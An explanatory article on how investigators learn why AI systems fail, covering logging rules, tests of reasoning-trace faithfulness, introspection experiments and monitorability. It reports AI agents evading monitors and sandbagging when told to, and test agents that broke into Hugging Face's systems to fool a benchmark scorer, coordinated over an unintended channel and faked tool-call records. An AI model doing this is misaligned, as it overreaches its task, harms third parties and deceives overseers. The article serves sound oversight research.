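How much investigators can learn from a log depends on the system's design. They could trace the error in the Cruise car because its software logged a readable output at each stage. A log from a vision-language-action model may contain no entry that a person could read as a decision.

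### What the law requires systems to record

Regulators have mostly required records of events. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020 for cars that can keep their lane on motorways without the driver's help, requires a "data storage system for automated driving". The system stores the date and time whenever the automation switches on or off, prompts the driver to take over, starts an emergency manoeuvre or detects a collision. For some events it also stores a reason, but only from a short list. For example, when the automation switches off, the record shows whether the driver pressed the switch, steered, braked or accelerated. Regulation No. 160 covers event data recorders, which store values such as speed and braking for a few seconds around a crash.

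These records help to settle whether the person or the car was driving. They are much less informative about why the car drove badly. From the Cruise car, a record of this kind would have shown a collision and perhaps the start of a manoeuvre, but not the misplaced track. (The UN regulations don't apply in the United States.)

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act sets a broader logging duty, requiring high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify situations in which the system may present a risk, monitor its operation, and follow its performance after it goes on sale. Other articles require the companies that supply and use such systems to keep the logs for at least six months. Article 12 doesn't require a record of the system's reasons, so a company could comply and still be unable to explain a failure.

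The duty does not apply yet. It belongs to Chapter III of the Act, and the AI Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed most of that chapter's obligations for high-risk systems. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems. Their original date was 2 August 2026, and they include AI used in employment, credit assessment and critical infrastructure, according to the National Law Review. High-risk systems embedded in products now have until 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing and rental companies.

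Article 12 mostly does not cover self-driving cars. The Act leaves motor vehicles to the EU's vehicle-approval laws, but lawmakers must take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules under those laws.

### Planting a cause

Because logs contain few reasons, people investigating a language-model agent often turn to its reasoning trace. To find out whether traces are faithful, researchers need cases in which they already know the cause. They can create such cases by planting a hint:

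1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and note its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different answer, such as "a professor thinks the answer is C".
3. Keep only the runs in which the model switched to the hinted answer.
4. Count how many of the traces in those runs acknowledge the hint's influence.

If the original answer was right and the hint is wrong, each of these runs is a failure with a known cause. The test then measures how often the model's account of the failure includes that cause.

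Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and switches to the hinted answer in 300 cases. Sixty of those 300 traces mention the hint, so the apparent rate of mentioning it is 60/300, or 20%. But a model's answers vary between runs, and some of the switches would have happened without the hint. If researchers repeat the questions without the hint and the model still switches to the same answers in 40 cases, the hint caused only about 260 of the 300 switches. If all 60 mentions come from those 260 cases, the corrected rate is 60/260, or about 23%.

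Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023 with *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the right answer was always option A. The models, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, then favoured A on new questions. Across the biases the team tried, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The researchers read 426 of the models' written explanations that supported a biased answer, and only one mentioned the bias.

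Those models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked for it. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct results, trains newer *reasoning models* to write long traces before they answer. Anthropic tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint and correcting for answers that changed by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hints it had used in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) gives the result as less than 20%, which is true of many individual settings but lower than either average. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so brevity alone doesn't explain the omissions.

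Anthropic also trained a model in environments where a planted hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a high reward. The model learned to exploit the hint almost every time, but in five of the six environments its written reasoning mentioned this in fewer than 2% of cases. An engineer reading that reasoning to diagnose the failure would have found almost no sign of the exploit in those five environments.

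Chua and Evans (2025) found a higher rate for DeepSeek-R1, which described a hint's influence in 59% of cases, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026), which reviews this research, points out that their comparison of reasoning models used only hints in which someone suggests an answer, on questions from a single collection. The same model can therefore score 39% or 59% depending on the hints and on what researchers count as acknowledgement, so neither figure is a general probability that a trace is true.

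Planted hints are also unusual. A model may have learned to argue from the question's content without discussing stray remarks in the prompt. *Lie to Me* describes later work that still found frequent unfaithful reasoning on ordinary prompts with no planted hints. But researchers don't know the cause of an answer to these prompts in advance, so they have to infer unfaithfulness less directly, for example from contradictory answers.

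### Altering the trace

Another test changes the model's written reasoning while keeping the question the same. Suppose a shop has seven boxes of 12 bottles and sells nine bottles, and a model is asked how many remain. It writes "7 × 12 = 84" and would normally continue to 75. The researcher changes 84 to 94 and has the model continue. If it answers 85, its answer depended on the written number. If it answers 75 without mentioning the error, it must have reached that answer without using the text. If it writes "wait, 7 × 12 is 84" and then answers 75, it has used the text to correct the mistake, so it would be wrong to count this run as unfaithful.

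In tests of Claude models, Lanham and colleagues (2023) cut traces short, inserted mistakes, and reworded the reasoning while keeping its meaning. Cutting a trace short shows whether the model needs the rest of it. Rewording checks whether the exact phrases carry information that a human reader would miss. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* inserts errors to test whether a wrong trace makes the model's continuation go wrong.

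As that paper's title suggests, the answer depends on how hard the task is. A model can often answer an easy question without any written steps, so the trace can be wrong without affecting the result. For harder problems, the model has to write down intermediate results and use them later, much as a person needs paper for a long multiplication. *Lie to Me* likewise describes faithfulness as depending on the combination of model, task and reasoning structure.

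A trace can pass this test and still omit the real cause. Suppose a hint makes a model prefer answer C, and the model writes an argument for C, reads it, and answers C. Changing the argument would change the answer, so the trace passes. But the hint determined which argument the model wrote, and the trace doesn't mention the hint. Someone diagnosing the failure would correct the flawed argument and leave the hint in place, and the model might produce a new flawed argument for the same answer. The test of whether the text led to the answer is therefore separate from the test of whether the text mentions what led to it.

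### Cars that write their reasons

Some driving models now write a reason before they choose a path. This would give an investigator a readable account of the decision, which a log of images and motor commands lacks. NVIDIA's Alpamayo-R1 (2025), for example, takes in camera video, writes a short explanation such as "slow down because a pedestrian is entering the crossing", and then generates a path for the next few seconds.

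To train it, NVIDIA needed driving recordings paired with reasons for the driver's decisions. In its annotation scheme, called Chain of Causation, software or a person first finds the moment in a recording when the driver made a decision. An annotator, either a person or a large vision-language model, then picks the decision from a fixed list, such as yielding or changing lanes, and writes a sentence linking it to the objects or conditions that explain it. Only things visible before the decision may count as causes. Without that rule, an annotator who had watched the whole clip might attribute the driver's braking to a cyclist who appeared three seconds later.

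The rule excludes impossible causes but can't identify the real one. Nobody asked the drivers why they braked, so the annotations are post-hoc best guesses that other people or another model made from video. If a driver slowed down for brake lights ahead but the annotator wrote about a pedestrian at the kerb who was visible in time, the rule allowed the annotation and Alpamayo-R1 learned the wrong association from that clip.

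NVIDIA also used reinforcement learning to make the model's paths match its written reasoning. A program converts the generated path into simple descriptions of speed and direction, such as "slowing" and "going straight", and compares them with the behaviour described in the text. The model receives a reward of 1 if both match, and 0 if either doesn't or if the program can't interpret the text. NVIDIA reported that this stage of training improved the agreement between reasoning and action by 37%, and the quality of the reasoning, as graded by a separate language model, by 45%.

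Measuring this agreement is useful because it catches false accounts, such as when a car announces a stop and then accelerates. But the score covers only the stated action, not the stated reason. Suppose a car slows down in 100 scenes that contain both a pedestrian and a braking lorry, and each time it writes that it is slowing for the pedestrian. It scores 100% even if it reacts only to the lorry. To test the stated reason, engineers could remove the pedestrian from a simulated scene and leave the lorry. If the car slows down just as much, the pedestrian was not needed to make it slow. They could also replace the car's sentence with "keep speed, the road is clear" and check whether its path changes.

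NVIDIA reports that Alpamayo-R1 planned up to 12% better on difficult scenes than a version that produced only paths. This is some evidence that the reasoning helps it plan. However, learning to write reasons may improve how a network handles traffic in general, even in scenes where the reason it writes is wrong.

### Monitorability

A trace can be useful without being a complete account of a model's reasoning. If an agent writes "the tests are too hard, so I'll make them always pass", a reader can catch it cheating even if the trace omits much else. Researchers use the term *monitorability* for how well a person or program can detect relevant facts about a model's behaviour, such as cheating, by observing the model, especially by reading its reasoning. In a 2025 paper mentioned by Gizmodo, researchers including several from OpenAI described reading traces as a valuable but "fragile" way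 to oversee AI agents.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, states that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers instructed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being caught, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage tasks. The longer system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports "significantly lower full-context monitorability" for Astra than for Sol at most output lengths.

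Forkast, a news site, reports from the same card that a measure of how well a model can control its reasoning text rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. The rise, which Forkast describes as an improvement, is a drawback for someone investigating a failure, because a model that can shape its reasoning on request can also write reasoning that suits its readers.

OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text, and concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the evidence from altered traces. If a problem is too hard to solve without written steps, the model has to write them where a monitor can read them. But many damaging actions, such as deleting the wrong folder with a single command, need very little reasoning.

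The evidence comes mainly from tests in which OpenAI told the model to avoid detection, so it shows what Astra can do more than what it usually does. OpenAI also says that Astra is better aligned than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol did. Astra may have misbehaved less, or its misbehaviour may have been harder to detect. To the extent that the flags depend on the model's written reasoning, the fall in monitorability makes it harder to tell which explanation is right. A count based only on the agents' actions would avoid this problem.

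OpenAI says it is still trying to preserve monitorability, but that the results show a need for ways to audit models without relying on their reasoning text. One possible addition is a confession, a separate report that a model writes after its answer and that is rewarded only for honesty.

### Reading motive from transcripts

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Logs could show much of what the agents did. To find out why they did it, OpenAI let three outside investigators read the agents' reasoning. Two were from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and one was from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, and they spent six days at OpenAI's offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on about 1,300 transcripts with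 unedited reasoning and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had sent one another.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. The benchmark's makers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and about 1,200 of them began communicating through a channel OpenAI had not meant to provide. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face.

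An early explanation, which The Decoder reported in July from OpenAI's own account, was that the agents had broken in to steal solutions to the benchmark. METR concluded instead that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

This motive makes little sense without the recorded reasoning. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the passwords that counted as proof of success. But they had read the benchmark's paper and believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject a password they had obtained improperly. METR understands that OpenAI ran no such check and that the agents could have received full marks by submitting the passwords. A log of their actions would show agents that already had the answers going to enormous trouble for no apparent benefit, without the false belief that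 explains why they did it.

To measure how common the motive was, METR had AI agents read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour and tag every reason given in each transcript, so one transcript could have several tags.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
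| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These tags hardly distinguish between the two explanations, because almost as many agents wanted solutions or records as wanted information about the scorer. METR's conclusion rests more on a second classification, in which the AI readers chose each agent's main motive. For about 60% of agents, it was to understand or reach the scorer, and for about 30%, it was to get solutions or other agents' records. METR says these motives were often hard to tell apart, because an agent might want old records to learn about the scoring. METR did not have time to check the classifications in detail.

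### How far to trust the transcripts

There are good reasons to take the agents' reasoning seriously. Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some wrote that it was unethical, which they probably wouldn't have done if they were trying to impress a reader. They tried hard to falsify the record of their actions but showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning. METR isn't sure why the agents thought the scorer would ignore their reasoning. One possibility is that OpenAI tries not to train its models on the content of their reasoning, so the agents may not have learned to write it for an evaluator.

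The agents wrote openly about the attack, but their stated motives may still be incomplete. In the hint experiments, models gave sensible reasons but left out an influence that had changed their answers. Similarly, an agent that found hundreds of others already attacking Hugging Face might have joined because they were doing it, then written down the purpose the others had given. Only 21 of the 100 agents received a tag for helping others and 25 for following an assignment, but the tags are based on what the agents wrote and could miss influences they left out.

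The log was less trustworthy than the reasoning in one respect. Agents had faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, so that either the recorded command or its output was false. METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique and could not rule out better-hidden cases. An aircraft cannot rewrite its flight recorder, but a software agent may be able to access the software that records its actions, so a log can be used to check the agent's written reasoning only if the agent cannot alter the log.

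The order of events was uncertain too. OpenAI's transcripts gave approximate start and end times for each run but no times for individual actions. METR looked for places where the time happened to appear in what an agent saw, such as the output of a command, and estimated the times in between. It tested this method against exact times that OpenAI retrieved for 20 actions and found it accurate in most cases. To check for missing transcripts, METR also searched for the actions that had sent 100 randomly chosen messages and found 93 of them.

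Most transcripts were also too long for people to read in full, so METR relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. These readers made mistakes that the investigators sometimes took a long time to notice, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, a reader described an agent's deceptive change to someone else's code without making clear that it was malicious. METR could not rule out that the readers had deliberately misled it. Some of the motives in the report may therefore be a model's charitable interpretation of an agent's account of itself.

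OpenAI set the period under investigation, selected the data with input from METR, and could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment apart from free use of OpenAI's models, and states that OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions except where the report notes it. The agreed scope excluded how the agents acquired their tendencies in training. This leaves out a large part of the cause, since the reasoning may show an agent's goal but not why the agent was willing to attack another company to achieve it.

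Behaviour offers some independent support. One agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's systems might be connected to the programs the agents had to attack. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, as we would expect if that was its real aim. But its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may have run out of time instead.

As a direct test, investigators could put new agents in a sealed copy of the environment, tell them exactly how the scorer works, and see whether they still attack. METR could not test the model behind about 95% of the agents this way because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident.

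## Can a language model observe its own internal states?

The agents that attacked Hugging Face left behind written reasoning that investigators could read. If an investigator had stopped one of them and asked why it had joined the attack, it would almost certainly have given a fluent answer in the first person. That answer would be evidence that nobody else could supply if it depended on the states that had led the agent to join. But the agent might instead have inferred its answer from the log and from general knowledge of how AI agents behave, in which case an outsider could have made the same guess. The same distinction applies to any model's report of its own mistake.

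The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977) that people often infer the causes of their behaviour from general ideas about what usually causes it, while feeling that they are remembering what went on in their minds. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and strongly favoured the pair furthest to the right. None of them gave its position as a reason, and when the experimenters asked about it, nearly all denied that it had mattered.

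### Comparing a model with an outsider

People ordinarily have privileged access to some of their own states. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of hunger, which a person feels directly but others have to infer from complaints or measurements. To test a model for privileged access, researchers give an outsider the same text and question. If the outsider answers as well as the model, the model's success requires no inside information.

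A language model's apparent self-knowledge is sometimes no better than another model's guess from the same text. Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a language model could tell, after writing a sentence, whether its temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it picks words, was high or low. Song and colleagues then asked a model for either a "crazy" or a "factual" sentence. According to Aoki and colleagues, the model generally reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. A different model that read the same text guessed just as well.

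*Looking Inward* (Binder et al., 2024) reports a more positive result. Binder's team trained a model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations, and trained a second model on records of the first one's behaviour to make the same predictions. The first model's predictions were more accurate, even though the second had learned from the same behaviour. This is important evidence for the view that models have some capacity for introspection.

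In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) accept that the result may involve privileged access but point out, as Binder's team did, that the model could be rehearsing. Someone who wants to know which fruit they would name if asked can think of a fruit without examining how their mind chooses one. Rehearsal is of little use for finding failures because it reproduces the mistake, so a model could predict its own wrong answer perfectly without any sign that the answer is wrong.

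Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) found no comparable advantage in judgements about language. A model's answers matched its own linguistic knowledge better than other models' knowledge, but similarity between models largely explained the difference, so a similar model's answers would have been nearly as informative. The results may differ because Binder's team trained its models to predict their own behaviour and Song's team did not.

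### Injecting a concept

Another approach is to create an internal state that leaves no trace in the text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, describes how he did this with Claude models at Anthropic, the company that makes them. He calls the method *concept injection*:

1. Record the activity at one layer of the network when the model is about to respond to "Tell me about bread." Subtract the average activity for the same request about other words. The difference, v, represents the concept of bread.
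2. Explain to the model that researchers can inject "thoughts" into its network and will do so on some trials.
3. Ask whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about. During the question and the answer, change the layer's activity h to h′ = h + αv, where α sets the strength. On control trials, change nothing.
4. Count a success only if the answer is coherent, claims a detection and names the concept, and if the claim comes before the model has mentioned the concept.

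If the layer held just two numbers, "bread" might give (3, 1) and the average word (1, 1), so v would be the difference, (2, 0). Adding v at strength 2 would change a state of (0, 4) to (4, 4). The model receives the same words whether or not v is added, so someone reading the question couldn't tell which kind of trial it was.

Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength, and less often at other settings. The best layer was about two-thirds of the way through the network. None of the publicly released Claude models reported an injection in 100 control trials, although the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3%.

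In one failure, with the vector for "ocean", the model denied detecting anything but added that "the ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The injection had affected its text without leading to an accurate report. In another, with "amphitheaters", the model began to deny an injection, wrote the word in the middle of the denial and only then reported one. It could have based that report on the word in its own answer.

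### Lindsey's four criteria

Lindsey counts a report as introspective awareness only if it meets four conditions. Suppose an agent reports that it opened the wrong sales file because it mistook 2023 for the current year.

- *Accuracy*: the description is true. The agent really did treat 2023 as the current year.
- *Grounding*: the description depends causally on the state it describes. If the agent had held the right year, it would have reported something else.
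- *Internality*: the influence runs inside the network. An agent that rereads its log, finds the wrong file name and infers a mix-up over dates fails this condition.
- *Metacognitive representation*: the model registers the state as one of its own states before putting it into words.

The last condition excludes a model that only outputs a word the injection has made more likely. When asked what it is thinking about, a model injected with "love" may begin "I am thinking about" and fill in "love" without having registered anything about itself. A question about whether there is an injected thought is harder to answer this way, because an injected concept such as bread doesn't supply the answer "yes". Lindsey considers the answers indirect evidence of a metacognitive representation and acknowledges that he has not demonstrated one.

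To check whether injection simply makes a model more likely to say yes, he also injected the same concepts while asking unrelated questions whose answer was no. Injection did not make Opus 4.1 answer yes more often.

### Noticing a disturbance without identifying it

The yes-bias was harder to rule out in other models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injected thought in another model as in itself. Even at a layer where it distinguished the two, a strong injection led it to claim in 29% of trials that it felt as though it had hands.

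At the better layers, the models still reported an injected thought more often than they made any of these false claims, so some real detection remained. Depending on the layer, Qwen reported an injection in 4% to 54% of its usable answers and Llama in 4% to 32%, with no false alarms in a few dozen control trials. They named the right concept much less often, at most 14% of the time for Qwen and 13% for Llama.

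The wrong guesses show that the models had little information about which concept was injected. A model with partial access to an injected concept should sometimes mistake "ocean" for "river". Instead, 75% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended towards concrete, pleasant and calm things. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual and then make up what it is.

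Three further experiments support this separation:

- They made the model write the concept word before the question. This raised the rate of correct naming more than the rate of detection, at every layer and in both models.
- They stopped the injection at the end of the question. Qwen detected injections about as often as before but mentioned the right concept much less often when the injection was in the later layers.
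- They counted the words in Qwen's answers before it named a concept. Wrong guesses came after about 12 words. Correct ones took about 43 at one layer, as if the continuing injection needed time to push the model off "apple".

Lederman and Mahowald compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of people, in which people can correctly sense that something has happened but make up what it was. The comparison matters for failures because a model gives both parts in one fluent answer. If a model says it detected an injected thought about an apple, there may be good reason to believe that a thought was injected but not that it was about an apple.

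### Answers that are already in the input

In another group of experiments, researchers derive a label from a model's internal activity and ask the model to predict it. Ji-An and colleagues (2025) had Llama models process short descriptions of actions, some of them unethical, and labeled the descriptions by the resulting activity. After seeing labeled examples, the models could predict the labels of new descriptions. Ji-An's team took this as evidence that the models were monitoring their own activity.

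Singh and colleagues showed that the labels can be predicted without looking inside the model. For some of the labels, simple classifiers given only the input words, encoded as the numbers that enter the network, matched or beat the models' predictions. For others, the team shuffled the ethical ratings before deriving the labels, which broke the connection with the meaning of the text. The new labels still described a real property of the model's activity, but the models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

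They found the same weakness in a test of conflicting beliefs by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026). A model that has learned that Paris is the capital of France reads a text claiming that the capital is Rome, then predicts how strongly its activity favours each answer. A classifier given only the words "France" and "Rome" did at least as well as the model.

Ji-An's team also reported that models can control their internal activity. Aoki and colleagues redesigned that test so that the text could not reveal the target. The model wrote the same sentence 50 times and received a score after each attempt. The score depended on its internal activity, such as how positive it was, but the model was not told this. Across four models and three sets of sentences, a few effects were statistically significant, but they were small and inconsistent.

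### Tampering or a strange prompt

Concept injection avoids this problem because the text stays the same, but Singh and colleagues raise a different objection. In Lindsey's experiment, "my activity has been altered" and "my state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials, so correct answers can't show which of them the model is detecting. To separate the two, Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left the network unaltered but used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with a concept.

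| Trial | Unusual state | Activity altered directly |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | No |
| Concept injection | Yes | Yes |
| Strange prompt | Yes | No |

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B passed the original test, with few false alarms on normal trials, but they often classified the strange prompts as injections. A second version added the option to answer that someone had manipulated the text. Llama still did little better than chance and mostly answered that someone had tampered with its activity, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened.

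This shows that the models could not detect tampering specifically. They may still have had access to their own states, since a strange prompt also makes those states unusual. The team could not test Claude because only Anthropic can alter its internal activity.

The test resembles the task of explaining a failure. When an agent opens the wrong sales file, its user needs to know whether the cause was internal, so the agent should be retrained, or external, so the file should be renamed. These models could not reliably tell the two apart, even when the internal cause was exaggerated.

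Singh's team also argues that passing both tests would not be enough to show introspection. A program could print "my activations were altered" whenever the numbers in some layer grew too large. Its reports would be accurate and depend on its internal state, but few people would call that introspection. In the team's view, introspection in the strong sense requires *second-order computation*, in which the model represents something about its own representations. Behaviour alone may not show whether a model does this, so researchers have turned to studying the mechanism that produces the reports.

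### How a model detects an injection

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, 2026) traces how language models detect injected concepts, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. It describes the network's activity with features from transcoders, which are related to sparse autoencoders and approximate what a layer computes.

When nothing unusual is happening, "gate" features in the later layers push the model's answer towards "No". An injection activates some of the hundreds of thousands of "evidence carriers" in the layers just after it. Each carrier responds to disturbances in a particular direction. Together, the activated carriers suppress the gates, which weakens the push towards "No" so that the model can report a detection.

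The team tested this by changing the gates' values directly. Returning the gates to their undisturbed values during an injection cut the detection rate from 39.5% to 10.1%. When nothing was injected, setting the gates to their values from injected trials led the model to claim a detection in up to 25.1% of cases. The gates are therefore an important part of the mechanism but not all of it.

Two results largely answer the objection about yes-bias. If an injection worked by pushing the model's activity along a single "yes" direction, a push and its opposite could not both lead to a detection. Yet for 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts, injecting the difference between the two concepts triggered detection in both directions. Disabling the features that pushed hardest towards "Yes" also made no meaningful difference.

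The results are also consistent with Lederman and Mahowald's claim that detection and identification are separate. Naming the concept relied mainly on later layers. When the researchers forced the model to name something, it gave the right concept in 58% of cases before they returned the gates to their normal values, and still did so in 46% afterward.

Singh's objection still applies, because many weak signals that together override a default answer look rather like an elaborate version of the program with the threshold. But Singh and colleagues cite the work as a first step towards the evidence they want.

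### Why a denial means little

The same study explains why a model may fail to report something its network has registered. Before its final training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. Macar and colleagues tested published intermediate versions of the open model OLMo and found that after preference training, it began to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. In preference training, a model learns from pairs of a better and a worse answer. Training on the better answers alone did not have this effect.

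But later training can also teach a model to deny having thoughts or internal states. Removing the direction in Gemma's activity that controls refusals raised detection at a moderate strength from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector to the network raised detection by 75 percentage points on concepts absent from the vector's training, with no false alarms.

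Lederman and Mahowald found a similar suppression. In trials where the models denied detecting anything, the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, but the later layers reversed the increase. A model's denial that anything went wrong is therefore weak evidence, since its training may have taught it to give that answer.

### Finding where the disturbance was

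Macar's team relied on another language model to judge the answers and on transcoders that only approximate the real network. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) avoided both in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*. They gave the model a prompt containing ten labelled words and injected a concept at one of them or at none. The model had to give the label of the word where the concept was injected, or answer "none" if there was no injection. They scored only its first output, so it couldn't pick up clues from its own answer.

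| Model | Right label after an injection | Right answer without an injection |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 89% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 63% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 66% | 88% |

Random guessing among the ten labels would be right 10% of the time. But the averages combine very different results. When the labels were digits in random order, Llama was right on only 13% of the trials without an injection, because it usually reported a disturbance that wasn't there. The researchers also tested only the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier trials.

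They then looked at attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. A group of 32 "gate heads" influences whether the model reports any location, and one or two "router heads" in a later layer influence which location it reports. The team set the gate heads to the values they had during an injection at one word, and the router heads to the values they had during an injection at a second word. The models named the second word in about 38% to 40% of trials and the first in 3% to 5%.

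A general bias towards "yes" can't explain correct choices among ten labels. In another check, the researchers put the concept words into the list without any injection, and the models seldom picked them out, so unusual wording was not enough either. However, a word in a list is much less strange than an instruction to be obsessed with something. Zou and colleagues count anomaly detection as introspection if the report depends on the internal change and doesn't simply translate it into words. Singh's team wants evidence that the model represents its own state, so the remaining dispute is partly about what "introspection" means.

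Locating an injection is more impressive when the information is harder to find. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) injected a vector four times as large as the normal activity while OLMo 3 32B processed one of nine sentences. Early in the model's training, a linear probe could read the location from the network with 98.3% accuracy, while the model itself answered at the chance level of 11.1%. By the end of its basic training, the model was right 89.6% of the time.

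The probe also did better than chance on untrained networks with random weights. The network's design alone spreads traces of a strong disturbance to later words, and the model only has to learn to use them. Rubin and colleagues conclude that a model can succeed without wider access to its own computation. Their probe doesn't show which information the model uses, but the result is a good reason not to extend Zou's findings to reports about reasoning.

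### A shared source for decisions and reports

None of these experiments concerns the reasons for a decision. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, study those more directly. They trained versions of Qwen3 to choose on behalf of 100 invented characters, such as a man buying a washing machine. Each character has five hidden weights p₁ to p₅, for qualities such as price and noise. The character's liking for an option is

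U = p₁z₁ + p₂z₂ + … + p₅z₅,

where each z is the option's value on one quality, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The model sees only which option the character prefers. Afterwards, the researchers estimate the weights behind its choices and separately ask it to state how heavily it weighs each quality. The weights are random, so common sense about washing machines doesn't help.

Accurate reports emerged much later than good decisions. After 1,000 steps of training, the largest model's choices correlated with the correct weights at 0.82, but its stated weights correlated with its actual ones at only 0.25. After 3,000 steps, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report its weights. Two smaller models also made good decisions, but their stated weights tended to correlate negatively with their actual ones.

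The researchers then asked whether an accurate report comes from the same parts of the network as the decision. For each part, they estimated how much it contributes to decisions and how much to reports. They compared the two lists a and b by their cosine similarity,

a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖),

which is 1 if the lists have the same proportions and 0 if they have nothing in common. With three parts, contributions of (3, 1, 0) to decisions and (2, 1, 1) to reports give a similarity of 0.90. If the report depended on (0, 1, 3) instead, the similarity would be 0.10.

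The study used 32 pairs of models. In each pair, both models chose well, but only one reported its weights accurately. The average similarity was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. Among the accurate reporters, decisions and reports both depended most on layer 38. Among the others, decisions depended most on layer 49.

This addresses a weakness in the earlier evidence, since a report can be accurate by coincidence, but that is much less likely if the report and the decision draw on the same parts of the network. The method also doesn't require anyone to understand the report. But the two groups overlap, and Atkinson and colleagues say that the method can't yet judge individual models. A low score is weak evidence against a report. In the main comparison, every accurate model was also built on the later stage of training, so some of the difference may come from the extra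 training rather than the accuracy of the reports. Shared parts also don't settle whether a model performs second-order computation, because it could use the same stored preferences to choose and to answer without representing that it is using them.

Training only the early layers of a medium-sized model made its reports much more accurate. The researchers suspect that the preferences must be stored early enough for later layers to turn them into words. If this is true more generally, a model's ability to explain a mistake may depend on where in the network the relevant information is stored.

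### From disturbances to failures

Injecting a concept into a model creates an unusual internal state by design, but an ordinary mistake may not create one. An agent that confuses two years may be in much the same internal state as one that gets the year right. An anomaly detector would then miss the mistake, just as a robot's monitor can miss a failure in a familiar-looking scene. This may be one reason agents remain overconfident about work that has failed.

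The prompt also helped the models by telling them about injections. When Lindsey asked Opus 4.1 only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers during injections suggested awareness of the injected concept. An agent in the middle of a task gets no hint that something is wrong with it.

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to a real failure. He forced Opus 4.1 to answer with an unrelated word, "bread", and then asked whether it had meant to say that. The model called the word an accident. When he injected the concept of bread into the model's activity before the forced word, it accepted the word as intended. The model was apparently checking the word against its earlier internal state. This ability could help an agent tell its own mistakes from actions that someone else put into its record. But the experiment also shows that an injected state can make a model take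 responsibility for something it didn't do.

*A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models* (Geiping, 2026) studies states that occur in normal operation. Some models send each word to a few of many "experts", which are specialised parts of a layer. Geiping trains models to report, for example, which expert layer 17 ranked highest for the word "cat". In one model, a random guess would be right once in 256 times, and researchers can check every answer. Geiping reports that models can learn this without losing other abilities. Such a report would accurately describe the model's own states, but knowing which expert handled the word "2023" doesn't explain why the agent opened that year's file.

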